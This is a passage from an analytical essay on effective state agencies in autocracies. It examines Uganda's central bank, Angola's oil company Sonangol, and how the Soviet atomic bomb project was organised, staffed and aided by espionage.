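Inflation also reached 12–13% in 2008 and 2009, which Hickey and Matsiko attribute to drought and food prices. They give a political explanation for the rise in 2011. A strong opponent had shaken Museveni in the 2006 election and factions in his coalition were demanding more, so he decided to win the next campaign by pouring cash into the countryside. The bank sold Treasury bills to raise money for the government, and Mutebile later admitted that he could not tell how much of it had paid for electioneering. The government also took $700 million from the country's reserves to buy six Russian fighter jets, which left the bank less able to support a falling currency. Food prices and a boom in bank lending added to inflation, but a report for the European Union concluded that economic causes could not explain the whole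 rise.

The bank's legal independence did not change in 2011, according to an index based on its statutes, but an index of its independence in practice fell to its lowest point since the reforms.

Mutebile's staff then regained some of what they had lost. High prices had helped set off street protests in 2011–12, which frightened the government enough that the bank could raise its interest rate to 23%. Inflation fell below 10% by the end of 2012, but growth suffered badly. A 2015 law lowered the limit on government borrowing from the bank from 18% of tax revenue to 10%, although the bank's officials had wanted zero. Before the 2016 election, they warned ministers and the president's office that another burst of inflation could cause worse unrest, and they tightened policy months in advance. The tightening worked, but campaign spending continued through the finance ministry's budget, where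 the bank's officials could not stop it.

Over the same years the central bank became worse at its other main task, supervising commercial banks. It closed three between 2012 and 2016, and a parliamentary committee found that it had broken the law each time. The first was the National Bank of Commerce, whose founders included Amama Mbabazi, then prime minister. Earlier in 2012 Museveni had asked Mutebile to investigate claims that Mbabazi was using it to build up funds for a presidential challenge, and Mutebile had replied that the claims were false. The central bank closed it anyway, although by the central bank's own figures, which some officials dispute, it had more than 97% of the capital the law required. In October 2016 the central bank took over Crane Bank, the country's third largest. It let one competitor inspect the assets some six weeks before the auditors' inventory was ready,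 although the law required the inventory first, and then sold the bank to that competitor. Depositors lost no money, but taxpayers paid heavily.

Bank supervision was easier to corrupt than the setting of interest rates, as Strauss's argument about contact with society would predict. Supervisors deal constantly with bankers and lawyers who have money and secrets, whereas a few trained economists can set interest rates largely on their own. ESID similarly distinguishes "logistical" problems, which small numbers of highly trained officials can handle, from "transactional" ones, such as improving the quality of public services, where pockets help less. By this standard, the work of a bomb laboratory is mostly logistical, although buying its equipment is not.

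Supervision also shows that reputation is an unreliable measure of output. Commercial bankers feared the head of the directorate, and one compared her meetings to a head teacher's sessions with junior staff. But a former director there told Hickey and Matsiko that critical findings about banks somehow changed after inspectors had filed them. The wider bank kept its good reputation until mid-2018, and Mutebile had been named African Central Bank Governor of the Year several times. An expert survey taken before then would probably have rated the directorate highly. The later testimony also needs care, because most of the interviews took place from March to May 2019, during a public scandal, and the bank's staff had split between the governor and his deputy.

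Museveni's choice of governor is close to what formal models of loyalty and competence describe. In 2015 he reappointed Mutebile, who had criticised him in public and was in poor health, instead of the deputy who had built up the bank's research directorate. Dropping Mutebile could have offended an important regional faction that had just lost the prime minister's post. According to people close to events, the president also trusted Mutebile to know when to stand firm and when to compromise, and considered the deputy too attached to the rules. By the time of the Crane Bank affair, Mutebile was on daily dialysis, and the officials who supervised commercial banks worked with little oversight.

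The decline affected more than one agency. *Pockets of effectiveness, political settlements and technopols in Uganda* (Hickey, Bukenya and Matsiko, 2021) counts the finance ministry, the central bank and, less consistently, the revenue authority as the country's pockets. It attributes their success to presidential protection, foreign support and the long tenures of "technopols", leaders with both technical and political skill. According to Hickey's *The politics of taxation in Uganda*, the revenue authority performed well in 1991–97 and 2005–12, yet the country still collects little tax for the size of its economy. In January 2023 Museveni attended a lecture in Mutebile's memory, and the Daily Monitor's *Museveni red-flags URA, Central Bank over graft* (2023) reports that he named all three organisations, among others, over corruption. The EastAfrican's *How Museveni's ‘new’ Uganda is eating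 once-forbidden fruit of liberalisation* describes the government as taking back the central bank's independence.

### Sonangol and the president's money

Angola's national oil company, Sonangol, kept its protection for decades, and its competence mainly benefited the presidency. Soares de Oliveira (2007) reconstructed the company's history in *Business success, Angola-style* from documents and interviews with ten current and former senior officials.

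The MPLA, a Marxist movement with Cuban military support, took power in Angola at independence in November 1975. Most educated people had fled. The new government nationalised Portuguese businesses and put unqualified political appointees in charge, and none of the important colonial industries recovered. It treated oil differently, because oil would soon be its only real source of income and would have to pay for the Cuban troops. A small commission under Percy Freudenthal, a white Angolan businessman whose family was close to President Agostinho Neto, persuaded the American company Gulf Oil to resume work against the wishes of the US government. The commission took over a Portuguese oil firm but kept many of its staff by arranging for their years in Angola to count towards promotion and pensions in Lisbon. On this basis the government founded Sonangol in June 1976. The company learned from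 Algeria's state oil company and from Arthur D. Little, an American consulting firm. Neto asked why a socialist state employed "imperialist" advisers, but allowed them when he heard that the Algerians used them too.

Neto could tolerate such unorthodox managers because he trusted them. They were party members from the tiny educated elite of Luanda, the capital, and many were friends or relatives of people in government. These ties seem to have made it safe to promote able people, as Jia and colleagues suggest shared careers do in China. After a failed coup in 1977, the regime killed tens of thousands of people, by some estimates, but it left Sonangol's senior officials alone.

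Sonangol's technical staff remained protected after a change of management. The company's second chief executive owed the job to his seat on the party's top committee and his friendship with the new president, José Eduardo dos Santos. He had no particular knowledge of oil, but he did not interfere with the technical staff. Oil output had passed its colonial peak by 1983, and it grew from 120,000 barrels a day in 1982 to 1.25 million in 2005. Foreign companies did most of the exploring and pumping, so output overstates what Sonangol could do. Its skill lay in negotiating contracts and keeping its partners' trust. The World Bank, the oil companies and the lenders largely agreed on this, although the companies and lenders were making money from the arrangement.

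From the mid-1980s Sonangol borrowed from Western banks against future oil deliveries, and it became the centre of a second set of public finances controlled by the president's circle. As much as half of a year's oil revenue passed through this system, which paid for weapons in the civil war. Commissions from its offshore accounts went to prominent members of the regime and foreign middlemen. The International Monetary Fund found that $4.22 billion had disappeared from the state's accounts between 1997 and 2002. The government blamed poor bookkeeping, but Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, replied that a company able to run complex offshore deals could manage a simple balance sheet. When the accountants KPMG got limited access to the books, they traced the main discrepancies to Sonangol, not to the foreign companies.

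Sonangol therefore made patronage more productive. Banks that would not have trusted a ministry would lend to it, and it used joint ventures to share business opportunities among generals, officials and their families. Meanwhile, Angola ranked 160th of 177 countries on the United Nations' Human Development Index. The arrangement continued after the civil war ended in 2002. Pambazuka News, discussing later work by Soares de Oliveira, describes a parallel system that grew far larger in peacetime, with Sonangol as Africa's second-largest corporation. Roque, in *Angola*, calls the company the economic motor of a "shadow" government under the presidency.

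The difference from Uganda probably lies partly in what each organisation produced. Dos Santos could divert oil money after Sonangol had earned it and leave the company working normally. Museveni could not take much money from the central bank without causing inflation, which the bank existed to keep low. A competent agency is safer from its protector when he can get what he wants without damaging its work. A ruler who wants a working weapon has no reason to disrupt the laboratory, but his relatives may be tempted to profit from its budget and imports.

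### Internal leadership or political context

McDonnell explains effectiveness by what small groups of officials do, and DeMattee values her book because it does not reduce everything to the will of an African "Big Man". Hickey and Matsiko attribute the record of Uganda's central bank mainly to changes in the political settlement. The two sides disagree partly because they set out to explain different things. McDonnell compared neighbouring units at about the same time, so the national political settlement was the same for all of them and could not account for their differences. Hickey and Matsiko follow one organisation over decades, a period long enough for political change to be easy to see.

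Uganda's 2011 crisis favours the political explanation. The central bank had the same governor, the same legal powers and well-paid staff, but it still failed at its main task once the president needed money. The 2006 election challenge and growing demands from within the coalition had already shown that the president was insecure, so the explanation does not rely on the raid on the bank as evidence of his insecurity, which would risk being circular.

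Political context cannot explain why the bank regained control of inflation while its supervision of banks got worse, because the president and the political settlement were the same for both. Mutebile's public campaign before the 2016 election mattered, and so did his habit of leaving everything to senior managers, which worked well in the research directorate and badly in supervision. The bank also does not fit McDonnell's picture of devoted insiders well. When researchers asked about its culture, staff talked about pay and perks, and Mutebile agreed that it was less "mission driven" than the finance ministry. A central bank can evidently stay competent for some years on good salaries and professional pride, though this may have left its staff with less to unite them when factions formed.

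In Angola the technical staff mattered more than the agency's head, but they could work only because successive presidents kept other claimants away. Leaders inside an agency can make good use of such protection and sometimes argue for its return, but they could not provide it themselves in either Angola or Uganda. Both cases are consistent with the hypothesis in Leonard's inventory that political economy is decisive in the end, although this took nearly two decades in Uganda.

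### Why success rarely spreads

Donors became interested in pockets of effectiveness partly because they hoped good practice would spread to the rest of the state. Roll doubted that it would, and the African cases give several reasons to agree with him.

In McDonnell's theory, a group works because it brings scarce able staff together, so sending its best members to rescue failing agencies would scatter them again. Starting new clusters looks more promising under this theory, but each would need its own supply of able staff and someone to protect it while it grew.

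Angola's government tried to repeat Sonangol's success by setting up a diamond company on the same model, but Soares de Oliveira reports that it failed. This was partly because of corruption and a shortage of qualified people, and partly because of the nature of the diamond trade. Oil came from a few large foreign companies working mostly offshore, whereas hundreds of legal and illegal businesses dug for diamonds, which anyone could carry away in a pocket. The national airline did somewhat better under capable managers. Executives who left Sonangol to start businesses generally prospered through their connections.

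An effective agency can also weaken other parts of the state. Once the presidency could run difficult transactions through Sonangol, it had less need of a working finance ministry or central bank, and both became marginal. The effect was milder in Uganda, where foreign donors and the government put years of training and money into the finance ministry and the central bank in the 1990s, but nothing comparable into the ministries for industry, trade and agriculture. When the National Planning Authority later pressed for large public investments, the finance ministry and central bank nearly always won the argument. Hickey and colleagues conclude that Uganda lacked the capabilities to pursue a different development strategy when its leaders began to want one.

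## How the Soviet atomic project was run and staffed

Stalin's atomic project was secret, had a single goal and needed physicists whose loyalty he doubted, whereas African finance ministries and central banks do routine work, much of it in public. Historians know more about the project than about most strategic enclaves because Russia published a large collection of the project's records in twelve books between 1998 and 2010. The count of twelve comes from Chernyshev (2025), who works at the laboratory that designed the bomb. His article celebrates an anniversary, so it is more useful for dates and numbers than for judgements.

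### A laboratory with 74 employees

Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. According to Physics Today, Stalin let it resume in September 1942 to find out whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Laboratory No. 2 opened in Moscow in April 1943 under Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist. A year later it had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. These staff numbers come from *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a history that a former Soviet economist wrote for the US Air Force Academy, largely from participants' Russian publications. In April 1945 the uranium mines of Soviet Central Asia had only 565 workers, including builders, and donkeys carried ore down from the Pamir mountains.

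On 29 September 1944 Igor Kurchatov complained to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that Soviet work on uranium had improved but the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov, 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). Other countries, he wrote, had concentrated scientists and engineers on a scale never before seen in world science. He asked Beria to order an effort worthy of a great state.

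Kurchatov had a clear research plan and could write to one of the most powerful men in the government, but neither brought him much money or staff during the war. After American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin expected the United States to use its new weapon to dictate terms to him. This threat led him to make a Soviet bomb his first priority, more than two years after able people had been put in place to work on it.

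### The Special Committee

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), Stalin's war cabinet, created a Special Committee to direct all work on atomic energy. Only two of its nine members were scientists. The table lists all nine members and their roles as Shamberg describes them.

| Member | Position in August 1945 | Role in the project |
|---|---|---|
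| Lavrenti Beria | Head of the interior ministry, with its police and prison camps | Chairman, also in charge of atomic intelligence |
| Georgy Malenkov | Secretary of the party's Central Committee | Made party officials cooperate |
| Nikolai Voznesensky | Head of the state planning committee | Put the project first in economic plans |
| Boris Vannikov | Munitions minister | Head of the First Chief Directorate |
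| Avraami Zavenyagin | Deputy head of the interior ministry | Vannikov's first deputy |
| Mikhail Pervukhin | Deputy head of the government | Had supervised the wartime work |
| Vasily Makhnev | Interior ministry general | Committee secretary |
| Igor Kurchatov | Physicist, head of Laboratory No. 2 | Scientific director |
| Pyotr Kapitsa | Physicist, head of the Institute of Physical Problems | Member until December 1945, when he left after a clash with Beria |

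The same decree set up a Technical Council to examine scientific proposals before they went to the committee. Eight of its eleven members were scientists, though Vannikov chaired it. The council only gave advice, and administrators dominated the committee that made the decisions.

Under the committee, the First Chief Directorate ran the project's mines, factories, laboratories and design offices, and coordinated other ministries' work for the project. Vannikov gave up his post as munitions minister to head the directorate. His deputies included a senior planner, a counter-intelligence general and a specialist in the chemical industry.

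The decree gave these bodies unusual freedom. The committee had its own staff, budget and account at the State Bank. It decided how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and the planners then had to enter the totals under "special expenditures". The Directorate and its institutes did not have to register their staff with the financial authorities. Outside organisations and individuals needed special permission from the State Defence Committee to interfere in their work or ask for information about it. The project's managers answered to one committee, whose chairman controlled the police, while most Soviet managers had to satisfy planners, finance officials, party secretaries and the police.

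Shamberg describes Stalin's control of the project as direct and daily, but the historian Evgeny Artemov considers this an exaggeration. In *Слагаемые успеха советского атомного проекта* ("Ingredients of the Soviet atomic project's success", 2020), he counts more than a thousand government decrees on the project between September 1945 and August 1949, or about five a week. Stalin usually approved them by signing a covering document. Stalin kept the last word on strategy, which Beria discussed with him in person, using papers marked for Stalin alone. After these meetings Beria would write on the papers that Comrade Stalin agreed, and order a draft decree.

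Apart from Stalin and Beria, only Vannikov, Zavenyagin, Kurchatov, Makhnev and Pervukhin knew the overall state of the work. Malenkov and Voznesensky sat on the committee but did not know many of the details. This secrecy protected the project from other officials, but it made Stalin depend on Beria's account, except when Stalin questioned Kurchatov himself.

Ministries that lost people or factories to the project could object, but they seldom succeeded. Draft decrees sometimes went to Stalin for approval even though they stated that several ministries disagreed. In September 1948 the Directorate proposed using a car factory under construction in Novosibirsk as the site for a uranium metal plant. The motor industry ministry had already spent 60 million roubles on the factory. The committee agreed to the proposal before anyone told the ministry's leaders about it, and they had a month to hand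 over the site and its buildings.

The project's managers could also refuse work that other officials had to do. Artemov, in *Атомный проект в системе народнохозяйственного планирования* ("The atomic project in the system of national economic planning"), recounts that Voznesensky's planners told every ministry to draw up a plan for the twenty years to 1970. Vannikov and Kurchatov objected that the prospects were unclear and that the work would take Kurchatov away from tasks due within months. Beria settled the matter with Voznesensky, and the managers did not write the plan.

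Even so, according to Artemov, the committee's political members often cut what the Directorate asked for, because they also had to keep the rest of the economy running. The project took about 3% of the country's capital investment in 1946–50, not counting what other ministries spent on their own factories to supply it. At a party meeting in July 1953, Zavenyagin complained that Beria used to tell the Directorate to stop spending so much and keep within the five-year plan. Beria had just been arrested, and everyone present had reason to accuse him of something. But Zavenyagin probably did not invent this charge, since the project was famous among officials for getting whatever it wanted.

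### One requirement, from laboratory to factory

The supply of graphite shows how a scientific decision became an order to industry. Kurchatov decided in 1943 that the main task was to make plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. He planned a reactor of natural uranium set in graphite, which slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Too many impurities in the graphite would absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction, so the laboratory needed purer graphite than Soviet factories were making.

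The Moscow Electrode Plant, which belonged to the ministry for non-ferrous metals, got the job of making the graphite. According to Shamberg, the plant had to adopt a new process and replace all its equipment, and it began production for the first reactor by August 1945. Its managers then concluded that they could not reach the specified purity and began delivering substandard graphite. This put the entire plutonium programme at risk.

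The Special Committee summoned the officials responsible, including Yefim Slavsky, the deputy minister in charge of graphite. In memoirs quoted by Artemov, Slavsky recalled leaving the meeting feeling as though he had been standing on a chair with a noose round his neck and someone had taken the noose away. The plant soon purified the graphite, but neither his account nor the report to the committee explains how. Slavsky wrote only that he and his colleagues caused havoc at the plant, and the report credited "organisational and technical measures" and the workers' ingenuity.

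Fear stands out in Slavsky's story, but the committee also connected laboratories more directly with factories. In the ordinary Soviet economy, suppliers were used to treating a customer's specifications and delivery dates as negotiable, and the customer could do little about it. In the atomic project, news of a fault in a factory's product quickly reached people who could order a minister to correct it.

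Kurchatov's team built the F-1 reactor with about 400 tons of graphite and 45 tons of uranium. On 25 December 1946 the reactor produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Europe.

### Whom the project hired, and whom it could spare

Slavsky joined the First Chief Directorate against his will. When Zavenyagin told him of the coming transfer, he asked his own minister for help, and the minister appealed to Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the leadership who supervised the ministry. Mikoyan replied that nobody would issue such an order without consulting him. When the order came out anyway, Mikoyan asked who would now go to Stalin to have it cancelled. Slavsky later made others take posts against their will. One engineer who tried to refuse a post said that Slavsky first promised him long holidays in the Crimea, then shouted that the engineer would do the job even if guards had to march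 him in.

The fullest study of the project's recruitment is a 2022 archive-based book by the historian N. V. Melnikova, which Artemov and Vodichev review in detail in *Staffing and Recruiting in the USSR Nuclear Project* (2023). The Directorate's personnel offices, party bodies and the security agencies jointly assessed candidates' "business and political" qualities. If they disagreed, the project's leaders had the final say and could overrule both the party and the security agencies on whether a physicist was reliable enough to hire.

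They used this power to recruit specialists whom other Soviet employers might have turned away. If the project needed a particular person, it did not matter that he was Jewish or not a party member. Recruiters also overlooked arrested relatives, relatives abroad and even a criminal record. Melnikova considers this pragmatism the key to the project's success.

Political criteria still applied when nobody insisted on a particular candidate. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the state campaigned against "rootless cosmopolitans", by which it mainly meant Jews. Many personnel officers, policemen and party officials saw Jewish origin as a sign of disloyalty and tried to limit the number of Jews in the project, especially among scientists and engineers. Recruiters also preferred members of the party and its youth league. The leaders' demand for skill reduced this discrimination but did not end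 it. A Jewish physicist could probably get in if Kurchatov requested him by name, but an equally able Jewish graduate without a sponsor may well have been turned down. Historians would have trouble finding such a graduate in the project's records.

For ordinary engineers, technicians and skilled workers, the rules were stricter. Artemov describes three stages of selection. First, the party's Central Committee told ministries and regional party committees how many people to supply, and they had to choose skilled, disciplined workers with unblemished biographies. The security agencies then vetted the candidates, and the Directorate's personnel offices made the final choice. Anyone who recommended a candidate was personally answerable for him, which gave officials a strong reason to pass over even a brilliant engineer if he had an uncle in a prison camp.

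Like the rulers in Roll's case studies, Stalin put trusted administrators at the top. Those rulers recruited on merit below that level, but Stalin's project relaxed the political tests mainly for scarce specialists in the middle and still applied them to the many lower-ranking people it could replace.

People were also less free to refuse to join if the project could not easily replace them. Recruiters usually tried to persuade scientists by promising better research conditions than they could get anywhere else. If persuasion failed and the project could not do without them, they received a mobilisation order. One future chief engineer asked his institute's party organiser to help him stay in Moscow, and learned that he would lose both his party membership and his job if he refused. But Melnikova found many people who ignored mobilisation orders and suffered no consequences, particularly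 when managers could easily replace them, and she disputes the common view that nobody could escape. Managers preferred volunteers because they expected them to work harder.

By the mid-1950s the nuclear industry employed more than 700,000 people, including builders but not the staff of outside suppliers. At first, many of the builders were prisoners. Women made up as much as a third of the workforce at the main plants, and more than half in the dangerous work of separating plutonium from irradiated uranium. No woman sat on the governing bodies or was among the main weapons designers.

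The project was short of specialists. According to Chernyshev, the country's main physics institutes had just over 340 physicists at the end of 1945, of whom about 140 worked on nuclear questions. The government opened special faculties at leading universities, and by 1950 they were sending the Directorate 1,200 graduates a year, who were not asked whether they wanted to go. Managers liked young recruits because they were easier to motivate with pay and promotion, and each new class made the project a little less dependent on the older scientists.

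Melnikova's findings call for some caution because she had only limited access to the records, and Artemov, one of her reviewers, belongs to the same group of Urals historians and admires the project's efficiency. The review gives no figures for how often leaders overruled the police, so the exceptions may have been common or limited to a small number of famous cases. The rule itself is more certain, because it is hard to see how the project could have staffed its laboratories without it.

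### Rival teams and police supervisors

Neither Stalin nor Beria could judge the physics, so they had no direct way of knowing whether a designer was right when he said that a task was impossible or needed another year and twice the staff. Artemov (2019), in *Мобилизация и конкуренция в советском атомном проекте* ("Mobilisation and competition in the Soviet atomic project"), argues that the committee dealt with this by giving the same task to more than one team.

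His main example is the machines for gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through very fine filters. The committee gave the job of building them to two large factories, an artillery plant in Gorky and the Kirov plant in Leningrad. By the end of 1946 each had built twenty machines of its own design. Gorky's were clearly better, and the Directorate ordered only those for the first part of the enrichment plant. The Kirov plant got new design managers and a thorough reconstruction, and it won the next round of tests, so the second part of the enrichment plant used only Kirov machines. The director of the Gorky plant, who was also its chief designer, lost both posts, but the plant received new equipment and later produced improved models. Between 1946 and 1952 the two factories developed more than forty designs. Seventeen went into production, nine from Leningrad and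 eight from Gorky.

The committee used the same approach for larger choices. It paid for three ways of making bomb material: producing plutonium in reactors, enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion, and enriching it by electromagnetic separation. Designers worked on both a plutonium and a uranium version of the first bomb before abandoning the uranium one. Two groups of physicists later pursued different designs for a hydrogen bomb. In the mid-1950s the government opened a second weapons laboratory, officially so that work could continue if war destroyed the first. The designers believed its real purpose was to create competition that would keep the first laboratory from growing complacent.

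Competition was expensive, but it let the committee compare rivals' work. A factory that called a specification unreachable risked seeing its rival meet it. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a second adviser similarly helps to keep the first one honest. Stolen American and British reports, which a special office translated for Beria, also helped the committee judge what was feasible.

Managers could still protect themselves despite the competition. They bargained for extra staff, equipment and housing before accepting a task, and those who expected sudden new orders exaggerated their needs. Artemov concedes that even the closest supervision could not reveal how much an organisation was capable of.

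Generals and officers from the security services closely supervised all the project's main organisations as government "plenipotentiaries" and reported to Beria personally. According to Artemov, no other part of the Soviet economy, before or since, put management and inspection in the same hands. This prevented the usual quarrels between managers and the police, but it also meant that the people best placed to warn Stalin about Beria's management worked for Beria.

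Staff at the most sensitive sites lived in closed cities they could not leave at will. People in the project used to say it cost a rouble to get in and two to get out. Recruiters sometimes promised scientists they could return to their old work after a year or two, but this rarely happened. Several prominent scientists left only after Stalin's death in 1953, and managers then promoted younger people faster to fill the gaps. Isolation removed most of a physicist's outside options, which in Zakharov's model should make him more loyal. It also seems to have created a common identity. Artemov and Vodichev report Melnikova's conclusion that the project's staff became a fairly autonomous community with its own norms and a strong sense of mission. In this they were much like the groups McDonnell studied in Ghana, although guards and fences helped set the Soviet community apart.

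Punishment was common at the lower levels. At KB-11, the laboratory that designed the bomb, managers disciplined 378 people in nine months of 1950, about one employee in ten, and sent 86 of them to court. The laboratory chose its staff with special care, but this evidently did not make discipline unnecessary. Among senior people, suppliers were in trouble most often. After one factory delivered a faulty valve for a vacuum pump, its managers went on trial and the head of the responsible ministry department lost his job. In April 1949 the minister of geology and his first deputy lost their posts because the search for rich uranium deposits was behind schedule, and several specialists faced charges of deliberately misdirecting it. Artemov considers such prosecutions of senior people exceptional, and thinks the committee meant them as a warning to others.

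### Beria as a manager

Many of the best-known stories about Beria are anecdotes from memoirs. In one, he visits the new gaseous diffusion plant in September 1949, when it is failing to enrich uranium to the required level and nobody can explain why. Beria tells the engineers that the country has given them everything they asked for, allows them three months, and advises them to start drying rusks, a Russian expression for getting ready for prison. Andranik Petrosyants, who supervised uranium enrichment in the Directorate, tells this story in his memoirs, and no transcript of the meeting exists. The physicist Andrei Sakharov told another story, in which Beria reminds a general who had chosen the wrong production method that there is plenty of room in the prisons.

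Beria's threat about the rusks, if he made it, cannot by itself explain the plant's recovery. The plant reached its planned output only around the end of 1950, more than a year after his visit, and by then it had received extra resources and new scientists, including Germans. The general in Sakharov's story kept his job and introduced the better method. In both cases, people who had failed got a second chance along with the threat. This was sensible because the committee had few others who understood the work.

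Scientists who disliked Beria still rated him highly as an organiser. Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, called him the embodiment of evil in the country's modern history and also "a first-class manager". Khariton wrote this decades later, and his own career had flourished in the project. Kapitsa's view is better evidence because he gave it at the time and as an opponent of Beria. In a letter to Stalin in November 1945, which Shamberg quotes, he granted that Beria was energetic, quick to grasp a subject and good at separating important matters from minor ones. But he complained that Beria held the conductor's baton without being able to read the score. He wrote that Beria and his colleagues treated scientists as assistants when the scientists should have been leading the work.

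Beria's strengths as a manager also came from his office. He could move prisoners to a building site, arrest a factory director and take a proposal straight to Stalin. Vyacheslav Molotov, who had supervised the project during the war, was also one of Stalin's closest colleagues, but Kurchatov had openly complained about how little Molotov achieved. Beria may have achieved more partly because he had more energy. But their results are not a fair test of their ability, because Molotov oversaw a minor project during a war for survival, while Beria took over when it had become Stalin's first priority.

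### Dachas, cars and suspicion

On the evening of 25 January 1946, Stalin met Kurchatov for an hour, with Molotov and Beria present. According to *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946), Stalin told him not to waste time on small-scale work or look for the cheapest methods, and to proceed "on a Russian scale". Stalin also said that scientists were so modest that they did not notice how badly off they were. The country had suffered greatly, he said, but it could still allow several thousand people to live well, and several thousand others better than very well, with cars and country houses.

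The same notes record that someone at the meeting, whom Kurchatov does not name, questioned whom four leading physicists were working for and whether their work was for the good of the country. The four were Abram Alikhanov, Kapitsa, Sergei Vavilov and Abram Ioffe, who had taught Kurchatov and many of his colleagues. Yet that April both Ioffe and Alikhanov joined the Directorate's new scientific council, and Alikhanov continued to run his own reactor laboratory. Stalin's circle could evidently suspect a physicist and still employ him. Kurchatov may have expected other people to read the notes, since he also wrote of Stalin's great love for Russia and Lenin, but he would have had less reason to invent the doubts about his own teacher.

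A decree of 21 March 1946 set prizes for particular achievements. For example, the leader of a team that developed a proven industrial method for making plutonium would receive a million roubles, a Stalin Prize, a nomination as Hero of Socialist Labour, and privileges for his family. Chernyshev reports that the government did pay such prizes from 1949 to 1953. Unlike officials who depend on a patron's favour, scientists in the project could know in advance which results would earn them a fortune, although they still needed Beria's approval to work on them.

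Ordinary staff also did well by the standards of a ruined country. Artemov cites a student on a placement at KB-11 who earned 1,750 roubles a month with supplements, nearly three times the average wage. The shops there stocked goods he had not expected to find outside Moscow. In a survey in one closed city, three-quarters of the residents who had arrived in those years said they had hoped for better housing, and 70% for good pay and supplies. Only 36% had wanted interesting work. They were recalling their motives decades later, but they had little reason to make them sound less noble than they were.

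Leading scientists more often mentioned the work itself. Sakharov remembered the grandeur of the problems and the chance to prove to himself what he could do. Many participants also believed they were saving Moscow from the fate of Hiroshima, and so had no moral qualms about building the bomb. This belief partly substituted for political loyalty, because a physicist who distrusted the party could still want his country to have the weapon. As long as he did, Stalin's doubts about his politics mattered less.

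### From the first reactor to the test

The project saved time by starting each stage before the previous one had finished. Kurchatov ordered the design of a full-scale plutonium reactor in March 1946, nine months before the experimental reactor F-1 first ran. Construction began that year at a closed site in the Urals, where the project also built one plant to extract the plutonium and another to turn it into bomb parts. If F-1 had failed, much of this effort would have been wasted.

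Vannikov and Kurchatov lived near the site for more than a year while workers installed the large reactor and brought it into operation. It started in June 1948 and reached its planned power on 22 June. According to Shamberg, repeated breakdowns forced the operators to shut it down for major repairs in January 1949, and it did not restart until the end of March. Extracting the plutonium was slow, since a ton of irradiated uranium yielded only about 100 grams. The extraction plant delivered its first product in February 1949, and on 14 April the metal plant sent Kurchatov an 8.7-gram piece of plutonium. By early August the metal plant had made the bomb's two hemispheres.

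The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, four years and nine days after the decree that created the Special Committee. Of the three methods, only plutonium was ready. Beria visited the failing diffusion plant the following month. The electromagnetic plant opened at the end of 1950, proved much less efficient than diffusion, and soon closed. Its buildings went to a factory that assembled nuclear weapons.

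## What the Soviet project relied on besides talent, and where its protection ended

The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a copy of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The design came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for Moscow while working with the British team at Los Alamos. Good managers and able physicists therefore do not fully explain the success. *Nuclear Technopolitics in the Soviet Union and Beyond* (Guth, Lüscher and Richers, 2018) credits a combination of Soviet nuclear physics, intelligence about the American project, captive German scientists, and the resources of the arms industry and the prison camps. How much each contributed matters because another autocrat could copy some of them more easily than others.

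### What the spies saved

In the 1990s, former intelligence officers and the designers of the Soviet bomb argued publicly over who deserved credit for it. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, some officers claimed that the success was due to their information, and the angry scientists published secret records to show what they had done. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton, the first bomb's chief designer, and Smirnov denied that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, had produced it. *Soviet scientists speak out*, an article from the same year, reports a lecture in which the two men cited the work of Soviet nuclear physicists before 1941.

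Neither the scientists nor the intelligence officers disputed that the stolen material existed. A 2012 post on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data, *rare photos of the soviet bomb project*, describes drawings of the bomb from the Soviet project, labeled first in English and then in Russian. The scientists also admitted that intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but they disagreed with the officers about how much work remained.

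Most estimates of the time saved fall between six months and two years, and the older ones are higher. In a November 1950 interview covered by the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the gain from Fuchs's spying at one to two years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) gives six months to two years for Soviet espionage as a whole. On that estimate, the test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without espionage. According to History Today, American intelligence forecast in 1946 that a Soviet bomb might arrive between 1950 and 1953.

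In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes argues that espionage spared the Soviets the Americans' dead ends, so they needed only a fraction of the money, time and manpower. The dates do not support his claim about time. Reed and Kramish (1996) point out in *Trinity at Dubna* that the Soviet Union took 32 months to get from its first chain reaction to its first test, and the United States took 31. Espionage therefore did not make this stage shorter than the American one, though the Soviet Union was working in a ruined economy and may have needed stolen information just to match the American pace.

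Reed and Kramish, two American weapons veterans, heard one reason for this at a 1996 reunion of the Soviet project's staff. Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in wartime London, said that stolen information had saved time but was useful only to scientists able to interpret it. Practical know-how was much harder to steal. One institute had devised a process for extracting plutonium that should have purified it by a factor of a million, but the actual factor was 860, and the chemists had to redevelop the process from scratch.

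The plutonium supply also limits how much time the stolen design could have saved. The project had enough plutonium for a bomb only by the end of June 1949, two months before the test, so the stolen design saved time only if Soviet designers would otherwise have finished their own after that date. Their own design, tested in September 1951 as the second Soviet bomb, weighed two-thirds as much as the first and was twice as powerful. According to Reed and Kramish, the designers began work on it only once they had the copy. If so, it took them about two years, and they might have had a design of their own ready by 1949 had they started in 1946. Information about reactors and materials may have saved more time than the bomb design did. For example, Kurchatov learned from it that fission products building up inside a reactor could absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction.

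Copying also reduced the risk of failure. Reed and Kramish write that the scientists disliked relying on the American design but expected to be executed if the test failed. Under that threat, it made sense for a designer to choose a bomb that had already worked, even if he believed he could build a better one.

The participants' memories cannot establish how much foreign intelligence helped the project. The intelligence went to one or two people, whose subordinates thought they were geniuses because they always guessed right. Most of the scientists who later said they had received no foreign help would not have known if they had.

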